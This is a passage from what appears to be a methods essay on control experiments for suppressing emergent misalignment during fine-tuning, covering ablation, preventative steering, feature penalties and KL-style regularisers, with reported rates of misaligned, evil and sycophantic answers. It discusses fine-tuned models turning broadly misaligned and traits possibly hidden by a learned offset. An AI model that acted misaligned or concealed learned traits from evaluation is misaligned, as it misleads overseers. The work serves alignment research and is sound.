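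An experimenter can at least check that a random projection changes the model's answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this and found that it changed 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, while ablating the target direction changed all 50 in both halves. But a control that changes many answers may still be the wrong size, because one altered word can change the rest of an answer.

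### Making the control remove as much

To match an ablation, the experimenter runs the starting model on a sample of the training data and averages (h·v)² over the layers and tokens where the projection will act. The control should remove the same average amount. Comparing medians also helps, because a few tokens with unusually large norms can dominate the average. Fine-tuning may increase the component along v, so the experimenter should also repeat the measurement on the untreated run after training.

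The simplest way to enlarge the control is to use a random subspace. In the example, each random dimension removes about 2 units, so removing 400 takes 205 dimensions. But the treatment deletes only one dimension, while this control deletes 205 and blocks the gradient along all of them. The control also removes close to 4% of the squared norm at every token, whereas a target direction might have no component at most tokens and a very large one at a few.

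Drawing the direction from the activations' covariance keeps the rank at one. The experimenter multiplies each of several thousand activations by its own random number, sums the results and divides the sum by its length. The resulting vector tends to point along directions in which activations are large, so ablating it usually removes far more than 2 units, though the amount is unpredictable. It can also overlap with the target direction. The average squared cosine between the two is roughly the target's share of the squared norm, here 400 / 10,000, so a typical cosine is 0.2. The experimenter should subtract that overlap before using the direction.

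Mixing a high-variance component with a random direction allows an exact size match. Suppose that principal component p has a mean squared projection of 900, and q is a random direction at right angles to it. Ablating 0.67p + 0.75q then removes about 0.44 × 900, or 400 units. This doesn't control for the information in p, which may matter to everything the model writes. Even two directions that each remove 400 units can differ in what they remove. If the projection on one is 20 at every token, ablating it removes a constant and loses no information that distinguishes one token from another. If the projection on the other averages zero with a standard deviation of 20, ablating it does remove such information.

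Scaling up the random projection changes the intervention. Removing 400 units along a direction that holds only 2 means subtracting the component about 14 times, which reverses it and leaves it 13 times its original size. Scaling can also reverse the component along a target direction. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) applies the formula h − α(h·v)v to finished models with α between 2 and 20. At α = 2 the component changes sign, and at α = 20 it becomes −19 times its original value. These settings test reversal more than removal, and their controls need the same α.

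Another option is to subtract (h·v)u, which moves the activation along a random direction u by the same amount that ablation would move it along the target direction v. This matches the size of the change at each token, not only on average. However, it leaves the activation's component and gradient along v intact, so the model can still learn to use that direction.

| Control for an ablation that removes 400 units | Squared norm it changes | What it leaves unmatched |
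|---|---|---|
| One random direction | About 2 | The size |
| Random subspace of 205 dimensions | About 400 | The rank, and variation between tokens |
| Direction drawn from the activation covariance | Varies, usually far above 2 | The exact size, and overlap with the target unless subtracted |
| High-variance component mixed with a random direction | 400 | The information the component carries |
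| Random projection multiplied by 14 | About 400 | The operation, which reverses a component instead of removing it |
| Shift of size h·v along a random direction | 400 | The removal itself, since the target component remains |

For ablation with sparse-autoencoder features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds other features to the control set in random order until the vector they jointly remove has the same norm as the target's, within a set tolerance. The number of features can differ between control and treatment, so the control may delete many weak features where the treatment deletes a few strong ones.

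No control in the table matches the treatment on every property, so I would not rely on just one. A covariance-drawn direction and a random subspace together cover rank and size, and if a treatment beats both, its effect is hard to explain by the amount it removed. If only one control run is possible, the diluted high-variance component is probably the best choice, provided the model still learns the task with it.

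### Meaningful directions as harder controls

Some experiments use a random direction that is orthogonal to the target. In a wide model, requiring orthogonality makes almost no difference, because random directions are already nearly orthogonal to the target. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random unit vector and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 5,120 dimensions that is about 0.014, and subtracting the overlap typically shortens the vector by a hundredth of a percent.

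Near-orthogonality also makes a random direction a weak control. A random direction corresponds to nothing the model computes, whereas almost any difference of means between two kinds of text does. Beating it may therefore show only that the target direction is meaningful, which few people doubted. Drake and Eberstadt, whose target was a persona direction, calculated how steeply the training loss changes as activations move along it. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and −0.37 on *secure* code, so about 70% of the apparent effect had nothing to do with the security holes. The slope for a random direction was about zero, so that comparison alone would have made the full −0.52 look like strong evidence that learning insecure code favours the persona.

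Drake and Eberstadt also projected the weight changes from bad medical training onto the persona direction and a sentiment direction. The scores were 2.40 and 2.00 respectively, so they labelled the result confounded. A comparison with a random direction alone would not have revealed the confound.

Sentiment is a convenient control because the experimenter can extract its direction with the same method as the target direction, using positive and negative text instead of answers with and without the trait. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* uses sentiment, formality and random directions as controls for a political direction. The researchers also subtracted from their target direction the components that aligned with maths, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. Removing a direction does less damage after this subtraction, so control directions need the same treatment.

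Drake and Eberstadt used a sentiment direction as a control when steering a finished model. The persona direction produced misaligned answers in 3.55% of cases, compared with 0.38% for a sentiment vector of equal length, 0.90% for a random vector and 0.55% with no steering. The sentiment vector has a meaning but produced no more misalignment than the random one, which considerably strengthens the case for the persona direction. However, this result only shows that the persona direction can induce misalignment in a finished model, and a direction could do that without being the one that fine-tuning relies on.

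A vector from benign twin data is a closer match. The twin has the same prompts and format as the harmful dataset, but harmless answers. The experimenter fine-tunes on it, subtracts the starting model's mean activations from the tuned model's, and rescales the difference to the target's length. This vector reflects the domain, the format and the general effects of fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a vector built this way from insecure code raised the rate of coherent harmful answers on one benchmark from 0% to 23% in Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from secure code produced no comparable rise. The vectors were again applied to finished models rather than during fine-tuning.

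The twin has to be benign in its effects as well as its content. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned a matched control for almost every harmful dataset in their benchmark and found little change in behaviour, except in Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code. That model shifted by 0.275 on their average measure of misbehaviour, while no other control exceeded 0.090. A direction taken from it could carry some of the trait. If ablating that direction reduced misalignment, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the effect was not specific to the target direction.

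A shuffled-label direction needs no new data. The experimenter takes the answers that produced the target direction, randomly reassigns the labels "trait" and "no trait", and recomputes the difference of means. If each new group contains half of each original group, the trait cancels out and only sampling variation remains. That variation follows the covariance of the activations, so a shuffled-label direction is in effect a covariance-drawn direction. It has the same advantages and is likewise not matched in size to the target. Its raw length shrinks as the number of answers grows, so the experimenter must rescale it for steering.

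A direction from a different harmful dataset is the most demanding control, since it may share part of the mechanism. Drake and Eberstadt ablated directions in Qwen2.5-32B after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had misaligned it. Ablating the model's own persona direction in a band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% at similar coherence. Ablating a random direction or one derived from insecure code did not remove the behaviour. These results support a direction specific to the medical model and count against a single misalignment direction shared by every harmful dataset.

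### The random control in Drake and Eberstadt's training runs

The published run closest to a full test of ablation during fine-tuning has only a random control. Drake and Eberstadt worked mainly with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained these on 6,000 examples of insecure code or the matching secure code, and in other runs on 7,049 examples of bad or good medical advice. Their standard setup trained a rank-32 adapter on all linear layers for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with loss on the answers only. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the weights at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

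They sampled 800 answers per condition to the usual eight questions. A local model judged the answers. It agreed with GPT-4o about misalignment on 97.8% of 678 test answers. Fine-tuning all the weights on insecure code produced almost no misalignment (0.34% in the instruction-tuned model). That left little for ablation to prevent, so they tested it on the adapter instead.

The treated run ablated the persona direction during training, and the control run ablated a random direction. Among answers written in coherent prose, 2.0% of the treated model's were misaligned, compared with 5.1% of the control's. Among all 800 answers from each run, the rates were 1.6% (about 13 answers) for the treated run, 4.4% (about 35) for the control and 4.75% (about 38) for the untreated run.

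They describe the random direction as "matched-norm" but never define the term for a projection. In their steering experiments, it clearly means equal vector length. In ablation, equal length is automatic and doesn't determine how much each direction removes. Where they discuss ablation in the finished medical model, the text calls the random control "coherence-matched", but the figure caption calls it "matched-norm". "Matched-norm" could mean that they adjusted the control to remove as much as the treatment, but they describe no such step, and the simplest reading is that both directions were unit vectors.

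On that reading, the size of the mismatch can be estimated from their own measurements. In the rank-32 run on insecure code without ablation, training shifted the mean activations by 8.8 units along the persona direction. The cosine between the whole shift and that direction was 0.112, so the whole shift was about 79 units long. A random direction in the 5,120-dimensional space would typically capture only 1.1 of those units. The persona ablation therefore blocked about eight times as much of the learned shift as a random ablation would, or 64 times as much in squared length. The loss slopes show a similar gap, since there is almost no gradient to block along a random direction.

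The control's 4.4% is therefore about what we would expect if the random projection had almost no effect. The comparison shows that removing the persona direction worked better than a nearly untreated run, but not whether removing an equal amount along another direction would have worked too.

The task-fit results are also hard to interpret. The treated model wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases and the random control in 10.4%, so the treated run kept about three quarters of the control's rate. Drake and Eberstadt take this as evidence that the skill survived. But in their inoculation experiment, the untreated adapter run scored 27.8% on what appears to be the same measure. The paper does not say whether the two evaluations are comparable. If they are, both ablated runs lost well over half of the skill, and the random projection had more effect than its misalignment rate suggests. Scoring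 an untreated run in the same evaluation would resolve this.

Each condition had one training seed. The gap between 13 and 35 answers is too large for sampling error alone, but one of the untreated seeds had also shown almost no misalignment. The result is a promising pilot, and I expect a size-matched rerun with several seeds to be more informative than further analysis of it.

### BLOCK-EM's features and their controls

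A penalty has no vector length to match, so the choice of control features matters more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose theirs in three stages from an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. They first compared the starting model with a misaligned version on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features whose mean activation had risen most and the 250 whose mean activation had fallen most.

In the second stage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the steering test described earlier. They scored each feature by the misalignment it induced in the starting model plus the misalignment it removed from the misaligned one, and kept the top 40 from each group. In the third stage, they repeated the test on each remaining feature, using the strongest steering that kept incoherence within the cap, and the best 20 became the penalised set. For the set in their main experiments, they required each feature to have some effect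 in both models but ranked features by how much they reduced misalignment in the misaligned model.

The penalty is one-sided. A feature that rises with misalignment adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the penalty if training raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, and adds nothing if training lowers it to 0.2.

On 29 held-out prompts, misalignment after financial-advice training was 40% without the penalty and 21% at λ = 1,000, with hardly any incoherence. Applying the penalty to the same financial-advice features in six training domains, at λ = 13,000, cut misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and task behaviour fell by 4.1% relative to the untreated runs. These results are strong across domains, but they do not by themselves show that the choice of features mattered.

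As a first control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features drawn uniformly at random from the autoencoder, and misalignment did not fall. This control has the same weakness as ablating a random direction. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are zero on most tokens, and training is unlikely to raise 20 arbitrary ones, so the penalty would have had little effect at any penalty weight λ.

The second control is much better. It penalised the 20 features with the largest activation shifts, without using either steering test. These features' activations shift during misaligning training, so the penalty has a change to counteract. This control reduced misalignment only partially, and the full selection reduced it substantially more. This is the paper's best evidence that steering tests identify features that matter more than their shifts would suggest. However, the two sets may share features,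 and any overlap could account for some of the control's partial reduction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu plot these comparisons without stating the rates, so the exact gap is unpublished.

For a third control, they kept the 20 chosen features but shuffled the signs that set whether the penalty stops each feature from rising or from falling. This substantially weakened the effect. They conclude that direction matters and that shrinking the features is not enough. But a one-sided penalty with the wrong sign mostly does nothing, because training pushes the feature in the direction that isn't penalised. If shuffling reverses about half the signs, the control is similar to penalising only about ten features correctly.

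In the paper's sweep over set size, penalising more features reduced misalignment, with a sharp drop at around 13 features. A shuffled set with only ten correctly signed features should therefore do much worse than 20 correctly signed ones, even if the wrong signs do no harm. The smaller set size also explains why penalising only the rising features or only the falling ones weakened the effect. A fairer sign control would compare the shuffled set with a correctly signed set of the same effective size.

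The number of features also mattered more than how they were chosen from those that passed screening. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built 15 sets using different misaligned models and ranking rules, and found that no set had a large or consistent advantage over others of the same size. Larger sets tended to reduce both misalignment and task behaviour. One set of 42 features did unusually well, apparently increasing task behaviour at λ = 10,000, but the increase is 40% in the text and 25% in a figure caption.

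A size-matched control for this method would pair each chosen feature with one that failed the steering tests but moved just as far on the training data in an untreated run, since that is the movement the penalty has to prevent. The penalty's value during treated training can't be used for matching because it stays close to zero once the penalty works, and it stayed there even in the longer runs where misalignment returned.

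## Controls for the sign, strength and timing of steering

Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length tests whether the steering vector's direction matters. The experimenter needs further runs to test whether the sign, strength and layer were suitable, and to measure how much of the effect comes from switching the vector off after training.

### Steering the other way

If adding αv works because the vector supplies what the weights would otherwise learn, subtracting αv should make the trait worse. The effect of a generic disturbance doesn't depend on sign, so if both signs reduce the trait by about the same amount, the vector is probably regularising the model or slowing its learning. A run with the opposite sign automatically matches the original vector's size and, unlike a random vector, stays on the same axis. This control is not very useful when the model trained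 without steering already shows the trait almost all the time, because the score has little room to rise.

Drake and Eberstadt ran half of this test. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering *away* from the persona, then sampled 800 answers from each run. The figures below are percentages of all answers.

| Steering during training | Misaligned, first seed | Range over three seeds | Mean ± standard deviation |
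|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 21.8–26.8 | 24.2 ± 2.5 |
| Away from the persona, strength 2 | 37.8 | – | – |
| Away from the persona, strength 4 | 51.2 | 48.0–51.2 | 49.7 ± 1.6 |
| Random vector of equal norm | 15.5 | 15.5–19.4 | – |

Subtracting the persona at strength 4 raised misalignment by 23 to 27 points in every seed. Lost coherence can't explain the rise, because incoherent answers count towards the total but never as misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to the optimiser overcompensating for the subtraction, which adds pressure to learn the persona. An experimenter trying to keep a model away from the persona could easily have chosen to subtract it, and would have doubled the misalignment.

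The random vectors lowered misalignment, so they are a better reference than the untreated run. Compared with them, the persona vector added at least 28 points, the gap between the lowest persona-vector run and the highest random-vector run.

Random vectors don't always have this much effect. *Shifting the Gradient* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly evil answers. A random vector of equal norm left 98% of the trait in place, while the evil vector reduced the trait score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100. The two vectors also raised the starting model's loss by similar amounts, from 3.70 to 3.94 for the random vector and to 3.97 for the evil one. The difference from the medical result may come from the data, the use of an adapter, or a score so close to its ceiling that a small reduction in the trait wouldn't show. The effect of a random vector therefore has to be measured in each new setup.

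Steering toward the persona on the medical data would show whether preventative steering works there, but Drake and Eberstadt steered toward it only while training on insecure code, with one seed. Misalignment did not rise above the level of the random control, and they conclude that pushing a model along the persona direction during training isn't enough to produce broad misalignment. But their explanation of the medical result predicts the same null result, because if subtracting the vector makes the weights learn more of the persona, adding it should make them learn less. By that reasoning, steering away from the persona on code would have been a better way to try to install it. The 7B model also showed little misalignment after training on code, so there was little for steering toward the persona to reduce.

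*Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* provides another test of the sign by treating sycophancy as a trait to maximise. It finds that negative preventative steering maximises sycophancy better than a negative form of inoculation prompting does.

### Several strengths, including zero

A sweep over steering strength α should include a run with the steering code active and α set to 0. With the same seed, this run should closely reproduce the untreated one, and a large difference suggests a fault in the code. The other strengths should be close enough together to show where the model stops learning the task.

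In a useful sweep, *Shifting the Gradient* rewrote every evil training answer in capital letters, so that the data taught both a harmful trait and a harmless style. A selective treatment should block the trait and let the model learn the style.

| Strength | Evil score | Capital letters (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 | 79.1 |
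| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 | 82.6 |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 | 86.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 90.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 | 89.3 |

At a strength of 1, steering removes a third of the evil score and the model still learns the capitals. At 3, it removes four fifths, but the model mostly fails to learn the capitals. Someone who tried only a strength of 9 would report an almost perfect defence and couldn't tell whether the model had simply learned very little. The rising coherence doesn't settle this, since a model that changed less would also stay more coherent. At a strength of 100, the model's typical answer is a string of code fragments, which scores zero for both evil and coherence.

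A coarse grid of strengths can miss the trade-off between trait and style. Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses it as a baseline and tests it at strengths of 1 and 5 to span the original range. In the sweep above, nearly the whole trade-off lies between those two values. Two points can't locate the best strength, which will differ with the data and the vector.

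Control vectors also need a strength sweep. When *Shifting the Gradient* trained models on sycophantic answers, the sycophancy vector at a strength of 1.5 lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 56.2. The evil vector looked like a weak control at 1.5, where it lowered the score only to 80.6, but at 5 it lowered the score to 59.2. On evil data, the sycophancy vector at 5 still left the evil score at 81.4. The two vectors have similar norms, so only the sweep shows that the evil vector works on both traits while the sycophancy vector works only on sycophancy.

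The experimenter can find out cheaply where a strength becomes excessive, by adding the vector to the starting model and measuring the loss on the training data. When the same vector is added at every token position t, the chain rule gives

dL/dα = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v.

While this slope is negative, adding more of the vector improves the fit, and gradient descent also pushes the activations along v. Past the minimum the slope is positive, and training pushes the activations back against the vector. For the evil vector, the minimum was at a strength of 0.75, and above 1 the loss was worse than with no steering. The trait score kept falling at higher strengths, to 2.8 at a strength of 9 on the ordinary evil data. Preventative steering therefore can't work only by supplying the shift along v that best fits the data. At high strengths it shifts the activations further than that, and the weights learn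 to counteract the excess.

### Steering at another layer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the original method steers the finished model at each layer and picks the one with the strongest effect. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this is layer 20 of 28. A layer control repeats the training run with the vector applied at a layer where it has little effect on the finished model. If the trait falls just as much, the result is no evidence that the model learns the trait at the chosen layer, although the vector's direction may still matter.

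A control that steers at a different layer can reuse the vector from layer 20, to test whether that exact vector works elsewhere, or use a new vector extracted at the different layer, to test whether the extraction method works there. In both cases the vector should have the same length relative to the typical activation at its layer, because activations tend to grow with depth and a vector of fixed length disturbs an early layer more than a late one.

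*Shifting the Gradient* gives some reason to expect that other layers could work. Before training, adding the evil vector at layer 4 turned the gradient against the trait at least as strongly as adding it at layer 20, with cosines of −0.026 and −0.021. A vector also doesn't need a strong effect on the finished model to work during training. On Qwen3-4B, a pirate-speech vector at strength 3 produced no pirate speech when added to the original model, but adding it during training on pirate answers cut the trait from 95.2 to 2.5. A random vector left it at 89.2. Choosing a layer by its effect on the finished model could therefore discard one that works well during training.

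The number of steered layers may matter too. Steering at one layer barely reduced hallucination in Tang and colleagues' Llama runs, and in *Shifting the Gradient* it lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0, at a strength of 9. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a sequel to the *Persona Vectors* work, steering at every layer brought hallucination down to its level before training. But that model was trained on true facts, whereas the others were trained on hallucinated answers. Separating the effect of layer count from that of the training data would require training on the same data with one layer steered and with all of them steered.

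### The switch-off problem

Evaluating a model without the vector changes the conditions under which it learned. Suppose the experimenter adds αv at one layer throughout training:

1. Later layers receive h + αv in place of h.
2. The weights at or before that layer can learn to write −αv, which cancels the shift. Later layers then receive what they would have received in an untreated run, and the rest of the learning goes ahead as if there were no steering.
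3. At evaluation the experimenter removes αv, but the learned −αv stays in the weights. Later layers now receive the untreated run's activations minus αv.

In this extreme case, the model has fully learned the trait, and a built-in subtraction hides it. Fine-tuning without steering and then subtracting the vector at inference could produce the same result, so steering during training would have no advantage except convenience.

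Write M(a, b) for the misalignment of a model trained with av added and evaluated with bv added. If the weights only learn to cancel the vector, then

M(a, b) = M(0, b − a).

A two-by-two design compares models trained with and without the vector, each evaluated with and without it. The table adds a fifth condition, in which the model trained without the vector has it subtracted at inference.

| | Evaluated with −αv | Evaluated without the vector | Evaluated with +αv |
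|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the vector | Extra comparison, M(0, −α) | Untreated run, M(0, 0) | M(0, α) |
| Trained with +αv | – | Usual treated result, M(α, 0) | M(α, α) |

The four cells of the two-by-two alone can't distinguish weights that only cancel the vector from weights that learned less of the trait because the vector supplied it. In both cases, switching the vector back on makes the treated model as misaligned as the untreated run, so M(α, α) = M(0, 0). M(0, α) is still useful because it shows how much misalignment the vector induces in a model trained without it.

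The extra comparison has to cover task fit and capability as well as misalignment. If M(0, −α) matches M(α, 0) on all three, a stored subtraction is enough to explain the treatment's effect. If subtracting at inference damages the model more, or needs a larger α for the same reduction in misalignment, training with the vector did something further. These evaluations need no new training runs, so leaving them out saves little.

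A random-vector run also has its vector removed for evaluation, so it controls for the general disturbance of removing a vector. It also tests whether the model learned to misbehave only when some cue is present. If the model becomes more misaligned when the random vector is turned back on, the drop in misalignment at evaluation came partly from losing that cue. In *Shifting the Gradient*, random vectors failed almost completely, which is evidence against both the disturbance and the lost cue as explanations for that paper's results. Random-vector runs do not control for the effect of subtracting along the target direction itself, whether the vector is off or on at evaluation.

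### Evidence for and against a stored subtraction

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* compares steering during training with steering at inference, at strengths that reduce hallucination to the same level. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 phrasings. Accuracy on rephrased questions rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more on other questions. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model at inference returned hallucination to its starting score of about 20 at a strength of 2.0, but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Adding the vector during training restored the starting score at a strength of 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%.

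A stored subtraction would not produce this result, because a strength of 1.25 would then have been enough at inference too, with the same accuracy. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, also fell substantially with steering at inference but hardly at all with preventative steering. However, the preventatively steered model learned fewer facts than the untreated one, and a less thoroughly trained model might also have hallucinated less. The reported results include no random vector or ablation, and no evaluation with the training vector left on. Tang and colleagues' inference-time runs are not a second case, because they steer the original model instead of the fine-tuned one.

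Other results suggest that the weights do learn to subtract some of the steering vector. The same follow-up applied preventative steering while training on correct medical answers and on the model's own answers. Neither dataset teaches the unwanted traits, yet sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, so the vector must have pushed the weights away from these traits.

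*Shifting the Gradient* measured this push in the activations with the vector off. Unsteered training on evil data had moved them 5.7 units toward evil, while training with the vector at a strength of 2 had moved them 7.0 units away from it. Steering also removed a trait that the model already had. The researchers further trained a model with an evil score of 91.7 on evil data, and the reduction relative to unsteered training grew from 8.9 points at a strength of 0.5 to 88.4 at a strength of 9. At each strength, the reduction was within 2.8 points of that in a model that started without the trait. The final score therefore depended on the vector's strength and hardly on the model's starting score, as expected if the weights learn an offset against a fixed vector.

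The same researchers also changed the gradient directly and left the activations alone, so there was no vector to switch off. At every layer and token, they forced the gradient's component along the evil direction to push against the trait. After one epoch on evil data, the trait score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 in the untreated run and 91.5 when they did the same along a random direction. Coherence fell only from 89.4 to 81.8. Preventing the trait therefore doesn't require switching off a vector. Deleting that gradient component instead of reversing it barely helped, with a score of 89.6. Because prevention required actively pushing against the trait, the usual explanation, that steering removes the need for the weights to change toward the trait, is at best incomplete.

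By the end of the steered run, the gradient computed without the vector pointed toward the trait more than twice as strongly as before training, with a cosine of 0.031 against 0.012. So fading the vector out over the last part of the run to avoid the switch-off problem would probably cause the model to start learning the trait.

A stored offset could also explain the rise in misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical experiment. Training with the persona subtracted could teach the weights to add it back, and that addition would remain once the steering was removed. Their own explanation is similar, but they did not test how much of the rise it explains. They do not state whether the vector was off at evaluation, and they report no results with it on or for the untreated 7B model steered toward the persona at inference. If the untreated model steered this way also gave about 50% misaligned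 answers, a stored offset would be enough to explain the rise. A general effect of switching off steering is unlikely, since the random vectors lowered misalignment.

### Why ablation can behave like steering

Ablation sets the component along v to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. In *Shifting the Gradient*, the starting model's activations on evil data had an average component of −22.9 along the evil direction. Ablating that direction would move them 22.9 units *toward* evil on average, four times as far as untreated training did. Ablation meant to remove the persona might therefore act as preventative steering with a large positive vector. If the average component were positive, ablation would steer away from the trait.

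A control can keep the average in place and delete only the variation around it:

h − (h·v)v + mv,

where v has length one and m is the average component in the starting model. This blocks the same gradient as ordinary ablation but doesn't shift the average activation. If misalignment falls under ordinary ablation and not under this version, the shift was responsible. A run that adds the constant −mv and ablates nothing tests the shift alone. Ablation also needs its own two-by-two, with the projection on or off at evaluation, and the untreated run with the projection applied at inference takes the place of the extra comparison.

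These runs would help explain conflicting results in Drake and Eberstadt. Ablating the persona direction during training on insecure code lowered misalignment, while steering away from it during training on medical advice raised misalignment. They conclude that removing the direction works for covertly harmful data and can backfire for openly harmful data, but steering only subtracts a constant. The weights can still learn along the direction, and the subtraction makes this more likely. The two experiments also differ in model size, and one trained an adapter while the other trained all the weights. Ablating the persona direction in the 7B medical setup would show whether the data or the operation made the difference.

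## KL, weight-decay and other penalties of equal strength

Controls that use random vectors, reversed signs or other layers vary the targeted intervention, while a general penalty replaces it to test what can be achieved just by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model. If a KL penalty leaves as little misalignment as a persona vector, and the model learns the task equally well, the experimenter didn't need the vector. The comparison is fair only if the penalty is comparably strong and is applied to suitable text.

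### Four penalties and what they hold in place

Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for the next token y, and p(y) that of the model in training. The KL penalty adds the average divergence between the two to the loss:

L = L_task + λ · mean over tokens of Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. With a LoRA adapter, a second forward pass with the adapter switched off supplies p₀, as Kaczér and colleagues point out, so the penalty needs little extra memory.

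L2-SP penalises distance in the weights θ, and LDIFS penalises distance in the activations:

L = L_task + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L = L_task + λ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x joins the activations at the chosen layers and all token positions into one long vector, and x₀ is the same vector in the starting model. Weight decay usually acts in the optimiser's update instead of the loss. In AdamW, the optimiser family that Kaczér and colleagues use, each step is

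θ ← (1 − ηω)θ − η · (gradient step),

with learning rate η and decay coefficient ω.

A model's weights can change a good deal with almost no KL penalty if its predictions on the chosen text stay the same. L2-SP penalizes the same change whether or not it affects any output.

The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the starting model gives an answer a probability of 0.001, and training raises it to 0.9 at the expense of the one alternative. The divergence is 5.9 with the trained model first, as in the formula above, and 2.3 with the starting model first. Putting the trained model first gives a larger penalty for new answers that were very unlikely under the starting model, so a report should state which order it used.

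Weight decay pulls the trained parameters toward zero, so its effect depends on which parameters the experimenter trains. For a LoRA adapter, the correction BA is zero in the starting model, so shrinking A and B pulls the model back toward its start, and weight decay acts as a weak form of L2-SP. In full fine-tuning, the same optimiser setting shrinks the original weights and pulls the model away from its start, which makes it a disturbance unrelated to L2-SP.

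When L2-SP is applied to an adapter's matrices A and B, it penalises their distance from their initial values. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes this distance but leaves the model unchanged. Penalising ‖BA‖², the squared size of the correction, avoids this problem.

### Penalties too weak to be controls

A run with weight decay can look like a control but have almost no effect. Over T steps with peak learning rate η and decay coefficient ω, decay shrinks a weight by a fraction of at most about Tηω. Kaczér and colleagues train on 5,400 examples in batches of 16, or about 338 steps, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient of 0.01. Decay therefore shrinks each adapter matrix by at most 338 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 0.034%, and the actual shrinkage is smaller because the learning rate falls during the run. In a shorter run of 92 steps at a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵,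 the same decay coefficient would shrink the weights by at most 0.007%.

Weight decay at the usual setting shrinks the adapter matrices too little to be expected to affect misalignment. Shrinking each matrix by 10% in the longer run would require a decay coefficient of about 3, which is 300 times the usual setting. Kaczér and colleagues use decay as a routine default and don't present it as a defence. But a paper that reported "weight decay did not help" at the usual setting would not have given it a meaningful test.

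Their LDIFS runs have a similar problem. They tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1, found almost no difference between them, and reported the largest. Even at that strength, misalignment and task fit barely changed, so the penalty was probably not restraining the model. These runs are therefore weak evidence about whether holding the activations in place prevents misalignment. Raising the coefficient until task fit starts to fall would test this.

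### The text on which KL acts

Kaczér and colleagues compute the KL penalty on the training data, so it acts on the same predictions as the task loss. When the task loss raises the probability of a bad medical answer, the penalty limits the increase. Any effect on unrelated questions is indirect.

The experimenter could instead compute the KL penalty on harmless general prompts, which would restrain the side effect directly and interfere much less with learning the task. This control is harder for a targeted method to beat. However, it requires additional text, which is a disadvantage compared with a targeted method that needs none.

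Kaczér and colleagues come close to running this control under another name when they add harmless prompts that the starting model answered itself. For an answer y drawn from the starting model, the expected loss is

average of −log p(y) = entropy of p₀ + KL(p₀ ‖ p).

The entropy doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so minimising this loss minimises the KL on those prompts, with the starting model as the first argument. So training on a starting model's own answers is a KL penalty estimated from samples. The two versions can be compared in the 7B results. Each cell gives general misalignment, then in-domain misalignment (the measure of task fit), as percentages of all answers.

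| Data | Untreated | KL penalty on the training data | Starting model's answers to harmless prompts, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 / 51.60 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 0.67 / 54.07 |
| Legal | 25.29 / 22.73 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.33 / 22.47 |
| Medical | 19.75 / 51.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 4.92 / 52.23 |
| Security | 26.25 / 16.83 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 0.63 / 17.67 |

On legal and security advice, applying the restraint to harmless prompts gives lower misalignment than applying the penalty to the training data. It also keeps all the task fit, while the penalty on the training data loses more than half of it. However, the models trained with added answers give more incoherent replies (16.13% against 2.25% on legal advice), and each figure comes from one run. Even so, a persona vector that outperforms a KL penalty on the training data has outperformed only the weaker version of the control.

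### Four meanings of equal strength

Different penalties are measured in different units, so giving them the same coefficient λ doesn't make them equally strong. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, KL with a coefficient of 0.1 removed over 90% of the misalignment, while LDIFS with a coefficient of 1 removed almost none. *BLOCK-EM*, which penalises 20 internal features, needed a coefficient of 13,000 for its main result. Experimenters have to match penalties on something measurable instead, and there are at least four candidates.

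| Held equal | How to measure it | What the comparison tests | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | KL from the starting model on a fixed set of harmless prompts | Whether the targeted method spends the same amount of change better | Drift on the misalignment questions nearly measures the outcome itself |
| Weight distance | ‖θ − θ₀‖, or ‖BA‖ for an adapter | Whether the method works only by making the update smaller | Updates of equal size can have very different effects |
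| Task fit | Held-out loss or in-domain behaviour | Which method leaves less misalignment for the same learning | A saturated score hides differences in learning |
| Side behaviour | Misalignment rate | Which method costs less for the same protection | Many strengths reach zero, and most of them are stronger than necessary |

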